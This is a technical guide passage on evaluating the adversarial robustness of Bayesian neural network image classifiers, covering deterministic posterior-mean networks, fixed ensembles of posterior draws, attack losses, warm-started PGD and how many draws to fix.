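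HMC calls for stored draws. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used stored draws when they applied FGSM separately to each of 100 networks from their HMC posterior. They also warn that several modes make it hard to tell whether HMC has run for long enough. Successive HMC draws tend to resemble one another, so it is better to take draws that lie far apart in the run, or from separate runs. (A deep ensemble needs no conversion, since it uses the same trained members for every prediction.)

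| Inference method | Version to build first | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field or function-space variational inference | Posterior-mean network | The learned means |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Network with dropout off | The trained weights, scaled as in ordinary testing |
| Laplace approximation | Network at the centre of the Gaussian | The original trained network |
| SWAG | Network at the centre of the Gaussian | The average over the training run |
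| HMC, or any posterior with several modes | Fixed ensemble, or one fixed draw | Stored draws |

Every other method in the table also allows a fixed ensemble, and the section on attacking several fixed draws covers how many draws the ensemble needs.

### Fixing the weights

Each draw has to be a whole set of weights, because the weights in a network depend on each other. Xiao and colleagues computed the mean and variance of each weight across the HMC draws, then sampled new networks one weight at a time from those Gaussians. Accuracy fell to 11.11 per cent, about the level of guessing, and was 82.34 per cent even after they had reordered the hidden units. So an evaluator should not create extra draws by combining weights from different stored ones.

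For a Gaussian posterior, the evaluator samples every weight once, copies the values into an ordinary network and saves it. The sampling has to happen outside the prediction function. In the code of Carbone and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues reprint, each call to that function samples a new network.

The same code makes it easy to build the wrong posterior-mean network. It stores an unconstrained number for each weight's spread and passes it through the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), to get a positive standard deviation. If the evaluator tries to remove the randomness by setting the stored number to zero, the standard deviation becomes log 2, or about 0.69. Copying the means into a network without random layers avoids the problem.

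It is tempting to leave the BNN as it is and reset the random seed before each call. This works if the code draws one set of weights for the whole batch and always does so in the same order. It doesn't work for code that uses local reparameterisation, a technique that reduces noise in training by sampling a unit's input instead of its weights. If the weights wᵢ are independent Gaussians with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the weighted sum a = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ is also Gaussian, so the code can sample it directly:

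a = Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ + ζ · √(Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²), with ζ drawn from a standard normal distribution

Resetting the seed fixes ζ, but not the weights. With one input, the formula becomes a = μx + ζσ|x|, so the effective weight is μ + ζσ when x is positive and μ − ζσ when x is negative. The function is deterministic, but no single set of weights produces it, so it isn't a posterior draw. Implementations also use a separate ζ for every image in the batch.

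Flipout, another technique for reducing training noise, samples one perturbation of the weights per batch and multiplies it by random signs that differ from image to image. With a fixed seed, the first image in a batch always goes through one network and the second through another, so an image that changes position gets a different prediction. The remedy for both techniques is to read off the learned means and standard deviations, sample the weights explicitly and load them into standard layers.

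To fix a Monte Carlo dropout draw, the evaluator samples one mask of active and inactive units for each dropout layer, saves the masks, and applies them to every image at every attack step, with the same scaling as before. Standard dropout layers generate a new mask for each image, so the saved masks have to replace those layers.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using a mean and a variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in that batch. In evaluation mode it uses stored values. The deterministic version has to run in evaluation mode, or the attacker can change the prediction for one image by altering another.

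A single switch often sets both dropout and batch normalisation to training or evaluation mode. Feng and colleagues found that Smith and Gal's code for classifying cats and dogs had put the whole network into training mode, which keeps dropout random but also makes batch normalisation depend on the other images in the batch. Smith and Gal evaluated clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate groups, so their detector of adversarial images could have distinguished the groups by their batch statistics. Switching the whole network to evaluation mode works if the deterministic version has dropout off. A version with a fixed dropout mask needs batch normalisation in evaluation mode while the stored mask is still applied.

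The stored statistics also have to match the weights. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* reports that SWAG worked well only when the batch statistics were updated for each sampled network, because different weights produce activations with different means and variances. The evaluator therefore loads the weights, passes training images through the network to recompute the statistics, and then freezes the statistics. A saved SWAG draw consists of the weights and these statistics. If the BNN under test uses one set of statistics for all its draws, the deterministic version should do the same, since the aim is to reproduce that BNN, not improve it.

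### What the network should output

A single network should pass its logits to the attack so that softmax isn't applied twice. Däubener and colleagues used a loss on the logits because their networks' probabilities were often saturated.

For a fixed ensemble, the evaluator averages probabilities, because the BNN does. Averaging logits gives a different classifier. If three draws in a two-class problem assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, the average probability is 0.6. Their logits are 2.2, 2.2 and −9.2, with a mean of −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.17, so the one very confident draw makes the prediction wrong.

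The attack should receive the logarithm of the averaged probability:

log p(y | x) = log( Σₛ exp(log p(y | x, θₛ)) ) − log S

Software libraries have a function for the first term, usually named "logsumexp", that avoids rounding very small probabilities to zero. Feng and colleagues' corrected code averages the probabilities and adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹⁰, before taking the logarithm. Both work in most cases, but logsumexp is more precise when a class has almost no probability.

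### Tests before the attack

The deterministic version should pass three tests before anyone attacks it. They take a few minutes and catch most of the mistakes above.

1. Repeated calls give identical outputs. The evaluator runs the same images twice without resetting the seed, then again in a different order and one at a time. Rounding on graphics processors can change the last digits, but the probabilities should agree to about 10⁻⁵. The gradients should match as well.

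2. Clean accuracy is close to the BNN's. The IVON results suggest a gap of less than 1 point for a posterior-mean image classifier, so a gap of several points needs an explanation. Small test sets leave some room for chance. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 20 of 1,000 images, and chance decides which, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points.

3. The labels agree with the BNN's. Two classifiers with 90 per cent accuracy can still disagree on 20 per cent of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones. Xiao and colleagues define agreement as the share of test images for which the two most probable classes coincide:

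agreement = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ŷ_det(xₙ) = ŷ_BNN(xₙ)]

Here N is the number of images, ŷ is the most probable class, and 1[·] is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise.

Two runs of the same BNN do not always agree, so the evaluator can measure how often they do and use that rate as the standard for the deterministic version. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a variational BNN matched an HMC one on 98.85 per cent of MNIST test images, even though the two used different inference methods. A deterministic version that matches its own BNN less often than that on MNIST is suspicious.

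Xiao and colleagues also use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. It detects differences in confidence that don't change the predicted label. In the sigmoid example, the labels agree but the total variation is about 0.11. High total variation with good label agreement is a reason to check for saturation before the attack, though the posterior-mean network may still be usable.

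### When a test fails

If repeated calls give different outputs, some part of the network is still random or depends on the batch. The evaluator can compare each layer's output across two calls and look at the first layer where they differ. The usual causes are active dropout, batch normalisation in training mode, and weights that the code resamples on every call.

If a posterior-mean network is inaccurate, the evaluator should test a single draw next. If single draws work well, the posterior probably has several modes, and the evaluator should switch to stored draws. If single draws also fail, the likelier causes are wrong normalisation statistics or a scaling error, though in some BNNs individual draws are much less accurate than their averaged predictions. The evaluator can distinguish weak draws from an error by building a fixed ensemble, because if the draws are only weak, the ensemble's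 accuracy should approach the BNN's as more draws are added.

If the posterior is Gaussian, an evaluator can diagnose a mismatch between the rebuilt network and the BNN more precisely by scaling the posterior variance. Cong and colleagues multiplied this variance by a factor τ to trade accuracy against calibration, with τ = 0 giving the posterior-mean network and τ = 1 the full BNN. If the rebuilt network's predictions, averaged over many draws, match the BNN's at τ = 1 but diverge as τ falls, the posterior is too wide for its mean to represent it. If they don't match even at τ = 1, the evaluator has copied something incorrectly.

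When accuracy is fine but agreement is low, it helps to look at the images the two networks label differently. If the BNN's top two classes are nearly tied on most of them, the disagreement is harmless, and the evaluator can exclude those images from the comparison and report their number. If the BNN is confident on them, the two networks have different boundaries between the classes, and a fixed ensemble is the better choice. An ensemble with as many draws as the BNN uses for its own predictions should differ from the BNN only by sampling error, so a larger difference means the code still has a bug.

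## Attacking the posterior-mean network

Däubener and colleagues call their attack MEAN. It computes one FGSM step on the posterior-mean network and then gives the resulting image to the BNN:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(E[θ], x, y))

E[θ] denotes the posterior means of the weights. The MEAN attack succeeds only if the BNN misclassifies the image. It needs a single gradient and no sampling, so none of the 50 draws that Däubener and colleagues used for scoring had been used to make the attack.

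The exact number of draws used for scoring matters little. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, attacked a BNN trained on FashionMNIST and measured 35.8 per cent accuracy with one prediction draw and 36.5 per cent with 100. The extra draws mainly reduced the standard deviation over ten repeats, from 0.92 to 0.39 points.

### A loss that survives saturation

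Because their networks were often saturated, Däubener and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that Carlini and Wagner had introduced in 2017, which works on the logits Z. In its simplest form, it is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

L(x, y) = max_{j≠y} Z_j − Z_y

This margin loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. Its slope with respect to the correct logit is −1, however confident the network is.

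Däubener and colleagues print a version of the margin loss that replaces negative values with zero, a cut-off that an evaluator should not copy. Their formula compares "an arbitrary logit" with the rest. If that logit belongs to the correct class, the loss and its gradient are zero for every image the network classifies correctly, so FGSM leaves those images unchanged. The cut-off makes sense when the attacker picks a wrong class as the target and minimises the loss until that class has the highest logit. MEAN did change the BNN's predictions, so the experiments presumably used a target class or left out the cut-off. Däubener and Fischer give the margin loss without the cut-off, which is the safe version when any wrong class counts as a success.

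### How MEAN compared with sampled attacks

Däubener and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks with mean-field variational inference, one on MNIST and one on FashionMNIST. They made 1,000 adversarial examples at each of several radii from 0.05 to 0.25 and repeated every experiment 20 times. The comparison attacks were FGSM with 1 to 20 posterior draws and ten-step PGD with 1 to 15 draws per step.

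MEAN was about as strong as FGSM with five draws on MNIST and with seven on FashionMNIST. It was stronger than PGD with one draw per step on both datasets, and as strong as PGD with two draws per step on FashionMNIST. All other PGD attacks were stronger than MEAN. The table gives each attack's time per batch of images in milliseconds.

| Attack | Draws per step | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
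| MEAN | none | 88 | 107 |
| FGSM | 1 | 122 | 119 |
| FGSM | 5 | 366 | 504 |
| FGSM | 7 | 499 | 700 |
| FGSM | 20 | 1,128 | 1,981 |
| PGD, ten steps | 1 | 699 | 1,068 |
| PGD, ten steps | 2 | 1,521 | 2,100 |
| PGD, ten steps | 15 | 8,507 | 14,771 |

MEAN took about a quarter as long as an equally strong FGSM attack on MNIST and less than a sixth as long on FashionMNIST. It was also faster than FGSM with a single draw.

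The comparison has some weaknesses. The networks reached only 95.6 per cent accuracy on clean MNIST images and 72.0 per cent on clean FashionMNIST images, while Feng and colleagues' BNNs reached more than 99 and 92 per cent. It is also unclear from the formula whether the sampled attacks averaged the draws' outputs or their losses. If they averaged the losses, a better sampled attack might have beaten MEAN with fewer draws.

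Däubener and colleagues also tried MEAN in adversarial training. They made about 30 per cent of the training batches adversarial and tested the resulting networks with PGD. Only training with PGD at five or ten draws per step gave consistently more robust networks. On MNIST, this took 592 seconds with five draws and 1,067 with ten, compared with 134 for MEAN. A BNN trained with MEAN needs testing with other attacks, because it may have learned to resist mainly MEAN's own examples.

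### What one gradient gets right

To see why a single gradient did so well, Däubener and colleagues took the gradient from 100 posterior draws as a reference and counted the pixels where other gradients had the same sign. On 1,000 MNIST images, MEAN had the same sign as the reference at about 70 per cent of pixels, a higher share than gradients from one, five or ten draws.

If the loss were linear and wrong signs were equally common among large and small gradient entries, an attack with 70% of its signs right would achieve 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the largest possible increase in the loss. The true share is probably higher, because two gradients are most likely to differ in sign at entries close to zero, which hardly affect the loss. This may also be why sign agreement doesn't exactly predict an attack's strength. MEAN's signs matched the reference more often than the ten-draw gradient's did, yet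 on MNIST MEAN was only as strong as FGSM with five draws.

A gradient estimated from ten posterior draws has random errors, which partly cancel over the steps of PGD. Using the mean weights instead removes the random error but gives the gradient of a slightly different function, and more steps don't correct that difference.

Däubener and colleagues suggest that PGD does well because it samples again at every step, so ten steps with one draw each amount to ten draws. Däubener and Fischer make the same point about iterative attacks in general. This explanation is incomplete, because PGD with one draw per step was weaker than MEAN, which only matched FGSM with five or seven draws. Ten separate draws help the attack less than a gradient averaged over ten draws, since each PGD step keeps only the sign of its own noisy gradient.

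Däubener and Fischer also provide a way to measure how well an attack direction suits the BNN. Let m be the correct class's lead over a wrong class in the BNN's averaged output, and α the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which m falls fastest. If the outputs are linear in the input, the perturbation has to reach the length

r = m / (‖∇ₓ m‖₂ · cos α)

before the wrong class overtakes the correct one. With a cosine of 1, the attack takes the shortest route. A cosine of 0.5 doubles the distance, and with a cosine of zero or less the attack never arrives. They derived this for attacks built from posterior draws, but the geometry is the same for a perturbation from the posterior-mean network. An evaluator can compute the cosine on a few hundred images, using fresh draws for the BNN's gradient. If it is close to zero on most of them, MEAN is unlikely to work and its failure says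 little about robustness.

### Overfitting to the mean network

Däubener and colleagues ran PGD on the posterior-mean network and found that the perturbations overfitted to that network and worked worse on the BNN, even though PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM on an ordinary network. They therefore used only FGSM with MEAN. They report the PGD result in one sentence without numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

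A small example shows how more steps can hurt. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by at most 1. Call the changes a and b, and suppose each classifier gives the wrong answer when its score is above 1:

posterior-mean network: a + 0.2b − 0.8ab

BNN: a + 0.5b

At the clean image, both gradients point towards raising both pixels, so FGSM goes to a = 1, b = 1. This perturbation scores 0.4 on the posterior-mean network, where it fails, and 1.5 on the BNN, where it succeeds. PGD with steps of 0.1 starts in the same direction, but once a passes 0.25, the product term means that lowering b raises the posterior-mean network's score. After 16 steps, PGD reaches a = 1, b = −1, which scores 1.6 on the posterior-mean network and 0.5 on the BNN. PGD has found the best perturbation for the posterior-mean network by using a feature that the BNN doesn't share.

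The product term is an interaction, meaning the effect of changing one pixel depends on the change to another. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that multi-step attacks produce perturbations with larger interactions than a single step of the same total size. The proof treats the multi-step attack as a long series of infinitesimal steps. Together with earlier evidence that multi-step perturbations usually transfer less well to other networks, this result supports the view that they overfit to the network they were made on.

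In early work on ordinary networks, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explained this as a trade-off. Single-step FGSM assumes that the loss is linear and so "underfits" the attacked network, while the iterative version easily falls into a poor local maximum specific to that network.

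Their remedy is to give the attack momentum. It keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here α is the step size and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. A direction that keeps recurring builds up, so it has more influence than one that appears at a single step.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. They used a radius of 16/255, and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the percentage of these images that each network got wrong. The Vision Transformer differs most from ResNet-50, since it isn't a convolutional network.

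| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Iterating the attack doubled its success rate on ResNet-50 but cut it by about a third or more on each of the other networks. Adding momentum recovered all of that loss.

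Iterating does not lower transfer success between every pair of networks. When Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception-v4 and tested them on Inception-v3, the iterative attack succeeded on 35.8 per cent and FGSM on 32.7 per cent. A BNN should also resemble its own posterior-mean network more closely than VGG-16 resembles ResNet-50, so the drop from iterating may be smaller, or absent on some BNNs. The only direct evidence is the observation by Däubener and colleagues, which comes from two small variational networks.

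An evaluator shouldn't tune the attack on the accuracy of the posterior-mean network, because the settings that bring it to zero may work less well against the BNN. The evaluator should instead save the perturbation after, say, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and score each version on the BNN. If the posterior-mean network's accuracy keeps falling while the BNN's starts to rise, the attack is overfitting to the posterior-mean network. The evaluator can then stop earlier or add momentum, though neither Dong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested momentum on a posterior-mean network. The best of the six versions may have scored well partly by chance on the posterior draws used, so it should be scored again on new draws.

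Attacking several sampled networks together is another way to improve transfer. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) explored this in *Efficient and transferable adversarial examples from bayesian neural networks*. However, an attack can overfit to a set of draws too.

### Using the result as a warm start

An evaluator can use both the exact gradient of the posterior-mean network and a noisy gradient of the BNN. A warm start finds an initial perturbation by attacking the posterior-mean network, then continues from it with PGD on the BNN itself. The second phase can undo any part of the perturbation that works only against the posterior-mean network.

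The warm start is most useful when the BNN's gradient is tiny at the clean image. With two classes and a lead of 20 in the logits, the cross-entropy has almost no slope. If the first phase reduces the BNN's lead to 3, the slope is about 0.05, which is large enough for PGD to use. If the lead is still near 20 after the first phase, the gradient is still too small, and the second phase needs a margin loss or rescaled logits.

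Feng and colleagues built such an attack, TransferPGD+, after they saw the gradients of Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network shrink under ordinary PGD. Smith and Gal had used the uncertainty of this network, a ResNet-50 with Monte Carlo dropout, to detect adversarial images. Ordinary PGD already fooled the detector at a radius of 10/255, but Feng and colleagues wanted a stronger attack.

TransferPGD+ is named after PGD+, a two-stage attack on accuracy and uncertainty. The first phase of TransferPGD+ attacked the network with dropout switched off. Starting from the resulting images, the second phase ran 40 steps of PGD on the BNN's uncertainty, with ten draws per step. Both phases used the BNN's predicted label instead of the true one, so that the images could not carry information about the true label. The attack reduced the BNN's accuracy to 2 per cent and fooled the detector.

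With two classes, 2 per cent may be the lowest accuracy this attack could reach. An attack that pushes each image away from its predicted label also corrects any wrong predictions it flips. If the BNN misclassified 2 per cent of the clean images, an attack that flipped every prediction would leave an accuracy of 2 per cent.

The first phase probably caused most of the drop in accuracy, since the second targeted uncertainty. Making the BNN more certain of a wrong answer would mostly reinforce the error. But Feng and colleagues didn't run the second phase without the first, and they give no accuracy for ordinary PGD on this network to compare with the 2 per cent. The result shows that the combined attack works, but not how much the deterministic phase contributed.

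The network was also an unusually easy case for transfer. In the code that Feng and colleagues reprint, dropout acts only on the features h just before the last layer, so every posterior draw computes the same features and differs only in which of them it switches off. Each draw's logits are Z = W(s ⊙ h) + b, where W and b are the last layer's weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies the features one by one by the entries of s. Each entry of s is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and so averages 1. The average logits are therefore

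E[Z] = Wh + b

which are exactly the logits with dropout off. For two classes, the gradient of the margin loss with dropout off is then the exact average of the gradients over all draws. The averaged prediction still differs a little, because the softmax comes before the averaging. In a BNN with random weights in every layer, the features differ from draw to draw as well, and the first phase may transfer less well.

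### Running and checking a warm start

For a test of accuracy, the second phase should raise the loss of the averaged prediction rather than attack the uncertainty. The first phase can be a single FGSM step with the margin loss, which adds almost no computation and is less likely to overfit. Images that already fool the BNN on fresh draws need no second phase.

The projection in the second phase has to keep the image within ε of the original image. Many PGD functions measure the radius from the starting image they are given. If the evaluator passes in the output of the first phase, a pixel can move by ε in each phase, and the attack will look far too strong.

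The second phase also needs enough steps to reverse the first. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by +ε or −ε, unless the limits of the pixel range prevent it. With a step of ε/10, a pixel needs 20 steps to cross from one side to the other, and more if the gradient is noisy. Forty steps allow for some noise, but ten would leave many pixels on the side where the first phase put them.

To find out what the posterior-mean network contributed, the evaluator can run the same second phase from three starting points:

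- the clean image
- a random perturbation in which each pixel moves by +ε or −ε
- the perturbation from the posterior-mean network

The random start is a control, since any move away from the clean image might escape a flat region of the loss. If the random start helps as much as the warm start, the weights of the posterior-mean network added nothing. The three runs should use the same number of gradients. A 40-step attack with ten draws per step uses 400 gradients, so a single FGSM step beforehand makes no real difference. If the first phase is itself a 40-step attack, the total is 440 and the other two runs should have 44 steps.

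When estimating robustness, the evaluator should count an image as broken if any of the three runs produces a perturbation that fools the BNN on fresh draws. PGD started from the clean image may succeed where the warm-started run fails, because the first phase can lead PGD towards a poor local maximum.

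## Attacking several fixed posterior draws

A deterministic version built from one set of weights leaves out most of the posterior. Fixing K posterior draws keeps more of it. An evaluator can then average the draws' class probabilities and search for a single perturbation that makes the averaged prediction wrong, or search for a separate perturbation for each draw and count how many of these attacks succeed.

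*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two relevant properties. Decision robustness means that the BNN's final decision, the class with the highest averaged probability, stays acceptable for every input in the allowed region. Attacking the averaged output tests this property. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network sampled from the posterior is robust over that whole region. Attacking each draw separately gives an estimate of this probability. Since a BNN's output is its averaged prediction, the check mainly needs the attack on the average.

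### One perturbation for the averaged output

The attack is PGD on a fixed ensemble:

```
sample θ_1 ... θ_K from the posterior and store them
δ ← random perturbation within the radius ε
best_loss ← −infinity
repeat T + 1 times:
    for k = 1 ... K:
        log_p[k] ← log class probabilities of network θ_k at x + δ
    log_mean ← logsumexp of log_p over k, minus log K
    loss ← −log_mean[y]
    if loss > best_loss:
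        best_loss ← loss
        best_δ ← δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of loss with respect to δ)
    clip δ to [−ε, ε], then clip x + δ to [0, 1]
return best_δ
```

The extra pass through the loop measures the loss after the last of the T steps. The evaluator then scores x + best_δ on the BNN itself, using fresh posterior draws.

The sampling line comes before the loop. Moving it inside would turn the procedure into EOT and make "best_loss" meaningless, because each pass would compute the loss of a different function.

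If the K networks don't fit in memory together, the code can process them one at a time. A first pass computes the probability each draw assigns to the correct class, which determines the weight of that draw's gradient. A second pass computes the gradients and accumulates their weighted sum.

A 40-step attack on ten fixed draws needs as many gradients as 40 steps of EOT with ten draws per step. But EOT computes them on 400 different draws, so it usually finds perturbations that work better on fresh draws. The fixed ensemble is more useful for diagnosis. If EOT fails and the fixed ensemble produces perturbations that fool fresh draws, EOT probably failed because its gradients were too noisy.

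### What fixed draws make possible

A fixed ensemble always gives the same loss for the same image, so if the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55 after one PGD step, the step caused the rise. If the weights were redrawn for each evaluation, the rise could also come from new draws that do worse on this image. Fixing the draws therefore lets the attack shorten its steps when the loss stops rising, keep the best perturbation so far, and compare runs from different starting points.

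The evaluator can also test the gradient code by changing one pixel by a small amount h, dividing the change in the loss by h and comparing the result with the computed gradient. On a random network this test is useless, because noise of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 10 in the estimated gradient when h is 0.001. On a fixed ensemble, a clear mismatch usually points to a bug or to an operation that blocks gradients. Testing in double precision rules out rounding as the cause.

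Fixing the draws also makes standard attack suites easier to use. Feng and colleagues recommend one such suite, AutoAttack, when PGD fails. It combines versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The step-size adjustment and Square Attack both rely on comparing losses. If the weights are redrawn for each evaluation, Square Attack can keep a useless change because a lucky set of draws raised the loss.

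AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomised models, which runs only the PGD variants and averages their gradients over repeated passes through the network. If each pass uses a single posterior draw, this amounts to attacking the average of the losses, the weaker of the two EOT objectives. Averaging several draws' probabilities within each pass avoids most of this problem. The standard version can attack a fixed ensemble without modification, as long as the ensemble outputs the logarithms of its averaged probabilities where the software expects logits.

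RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, accepts only classifiers with a deterministic forward pass. A BNN can therefore enter only as a deterministic version, and its score describes that version. The score also applies to the deployed BNN if the people who deploy it keep the same draws fixed.

### Overfitting to the draws

A perturbation made on K fixed draws exploits weaknesses that the whole posterior shares, but also accidents of those K networks. The accidents make the attack look stronger than it is, in the same way that a model's training error looks better than its test error. (The previous section described the same problem for the posterior-mean network.)

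Write L_K(δ) for the loss that perturbation δ causes on K draws, and E for the average over all possible choices of those draws. Then

E[ max_δ L_K(δ) ] ≥ max_δ E[ L_K(δ) ]

This holds because, on any particular set of draws, an attack that finds the maximum for that set does at least as well as the one perturbation that does best on average. If L_K is the average of the losses, the right-hand side equals the highest expected loss that one perturbation can achieve on the BNN.

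If L_K is the loss of the averaged prediction, the fixed ensemble overstates the attack's effect for a second reason. Small ensembles have a higher loss than large ones on average, even without an attack. Suppose half of all posterior draws give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The averaged prediction over the whole posterior is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. A single draw has a loss of either 0.11 or 2.30, which averages 1.20.

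A linear example shows how large the overfitting can be. Suppose an image has 784 inputs, as in MNIST, and each draw's loss is linear in them. Each draw's gradient equals the posterior mean gradient, which has length 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input. The expected squared length of the noise is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, so in a typical draw the noise is 2.8 times as long as the mean gradient. Averaging the gradients of K draws divides the expected squared length of the noise by K.

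If the radius limits the L₂ norm, the best perturbation for the fixed draws points along their average gradient. For each unit of radius, the loss rises by about

on the fixed draws: √(1 + 7.84/K)

on fresh draws: 1 / √(1 + 7.84/K)

An attacker who knew the exact mean gradient would gain 1 on fresh draws, and no direction can do better.

| Fixed draws, K | Gain on the fixed draws | Gain on fresh draws |
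|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

With one fixed posterior draw, the attack looks almost nine times as strong as it is on fresh draws. With 100 fixed draws, the difference is about 8 per cent.

Attacks that use only the gradient's sign show a similar pattern. If every entry of the mean gradient has the same size, attacking one fixed draw produces a gain that is 2.4 times the best possible when measured on that draw and 0.28 times when measured on fresh draws. With ten fixed draws, the figures are 1.1 and 0.74.

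### How many draws to fix

The table suggests a simple rule, which is to raise K until the gain on fresh draws has nearly caught up with the gain on the fixed ones. In the linear case, a small trial run can predict when this will happen. Let ρ be the total variance of the gradient, summed over all inputs, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. In the example, ρ is 7.84. Let q be the gain on the fixed draws divided by the gain on fresh ones. Then

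q = 1 + ρ/K, so ρ = K(q − 1)

The gain on fresh draws is a fraction 1/√q of the best possible gain. To reach a fraction f, the evaluator needs

K ≥ ρ · f² / (1 − f²)

With ρ = 7.84, it takes 34 draws to reach 90 per cent of the best gain, 73 to reach 95 per cent and 387 to reach 99 per cent. The noise doesn't have to be independent between pixels, because the formula depends only on its total variance. However, the approximation gets worse if nearly all the noise lies in a few directions.

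For the trial, the evaluator can attack ten fixed draws on a few hundred images at a small radius, where the loss is close to linear. The gain is the loss after the attack minus the loss on the clean image, measured on the same draws. The fresh ensembles should also have ten draws each, since small ensembles have higher losses. Averaging over several of them makes the estimate steadier. If the loss rises by 0.40 on the fixed draws and 0.25 on fresh ones, q is 1.6 and ρ is about 6, so about 26 draws should be enough for 90 per cent.

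Real networks are not linear, so the evaluator should confirm the choice of K at the full radius. If doubling K no longer lowers the BNN's accuracy on fresh draws, K is large enough. Images whose perturbations already fool the BNN don't need more draws.

The rule gives very different answers when the draws' gradients nearly cancel. If the noise stays the same but the mean gradient has length 0.1 instead of 1, ρ is 784. An attack on ten fixed draws then gains 0.89 per unit of radius on those draws but only 0.01 on fresh ones, and reaching 90 per cent of the best gain would take more than 3,300 draws. An evaluator who looked only at the fixed ensemble would report a strong attack that barely affects the BNN. Removing the randomness gives the attack a gradient it can follow, but most of that gradient is noise specific to the ten draws. The attack may still be worth running as a warm start, because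 it can move the image to a region where the draws' gradients agree.

Each new HMC draw takes a lot of computation, so the evaluation needs some planning. Wicker and colleagues treat an HMC posterior as a distribution over the finite set of stored weights. A BNN that predicts with all of its stored draws is a fixed ensemble, so attacking it needs no fresh draws. But to test how the posterior behaves beyond those draws, the evaluator has to set some aside before the attack, preferably from separate runs.

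Several posterior draws can also help an attacker who has no access to the target. Gubri and colleagues sampled surrogate networks from an approximate posterior and attacked them together to fool a different network. An attacker with white-box access to a BNN has an easier task, because the attack and the prediction use draws from the same posterior.

### When an attack on one set of draws fails on another

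The distance formula in the previous section comes from a theorem of Däubener and Fischer about attacks made with one set of draws and predictions made with another. If the outputs are linear in the input, a correct prediction survives exactly when the perturbation is shorter than that distance for every wrong class. The distance uses the lead and its gradient computed on the prediction draws.

A prediction can survive an attack because the predicted class has a large lead over the others, because that lead falls slowly in every direction (its gradient is small), or because the perturbation points in the wrong direction. The first two reasons also protect ordinary networks. The third matters more in a Bayesian neural network, because the attack and the prediction use different posterior draws. Using more draws in the attack reduces the variance of its direction and brings it closer to the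 direction in which the lead falls fastest.

Däubener and Fischer also proved a version for curved outputs, which adds a term for how fast the gradient can change. They tested both on the first 100 FashionMNIST test images, using a BNN smoothed with random noise so that its curvature had a known limit. At small radii, the share of images that satisfied the linear condition closely matched the accuracy under attack. The share guaranteed robust by the version for curved outputs approached zero as the radius grew. That version is valid but too cautious to be of much use, so an evaluator can rely on the linear condition as an approximation near the clean image.

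They then varied the number of attack draws, mostly in single-step attacks. The single-step results apply directly to fixed ensembles, because a one-step attack cannot resample. The clearest figures are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an adversarially trained ResNet with a Laplace approximation over its last-layer weights.

| Attack draws | Accuracy under attack, per cent | Average cosine |
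|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.9 | 0.268 |

Attacking ten draws lowered the network's accuracy by 4.1 points more than attacking one, and accuracy was still falling at ten. The number of draws needed varied a lot between networks. A dropout network on CIFAR-10 lost almost no further accuracy beyond five draws, while a variational BNN on FashionMNIST still lost a little between 100 and 1,000.

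Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of ρ for two real networks. They trained the same FashionMNIST architecture as a BNN and as an "infinite mixture", which also has random weights but learns their distribution by maximum likelihood. For the BNN, the mean gradient had a length of 0.52 and its entries had an average standard deviation of 0.032. With 784 inputs, this makes ρ about 2.9, so about 12 draws should give 90 per cent of the best gain. For the infinite mixture, the mean gradient had a length of 0.50 but the average standard deviation was 0.096, which makes ρ about 28 and raises the number of draws to about 120. Both estimates of ρ are probably too low, because squaring an average standard deviation understates the total variance.

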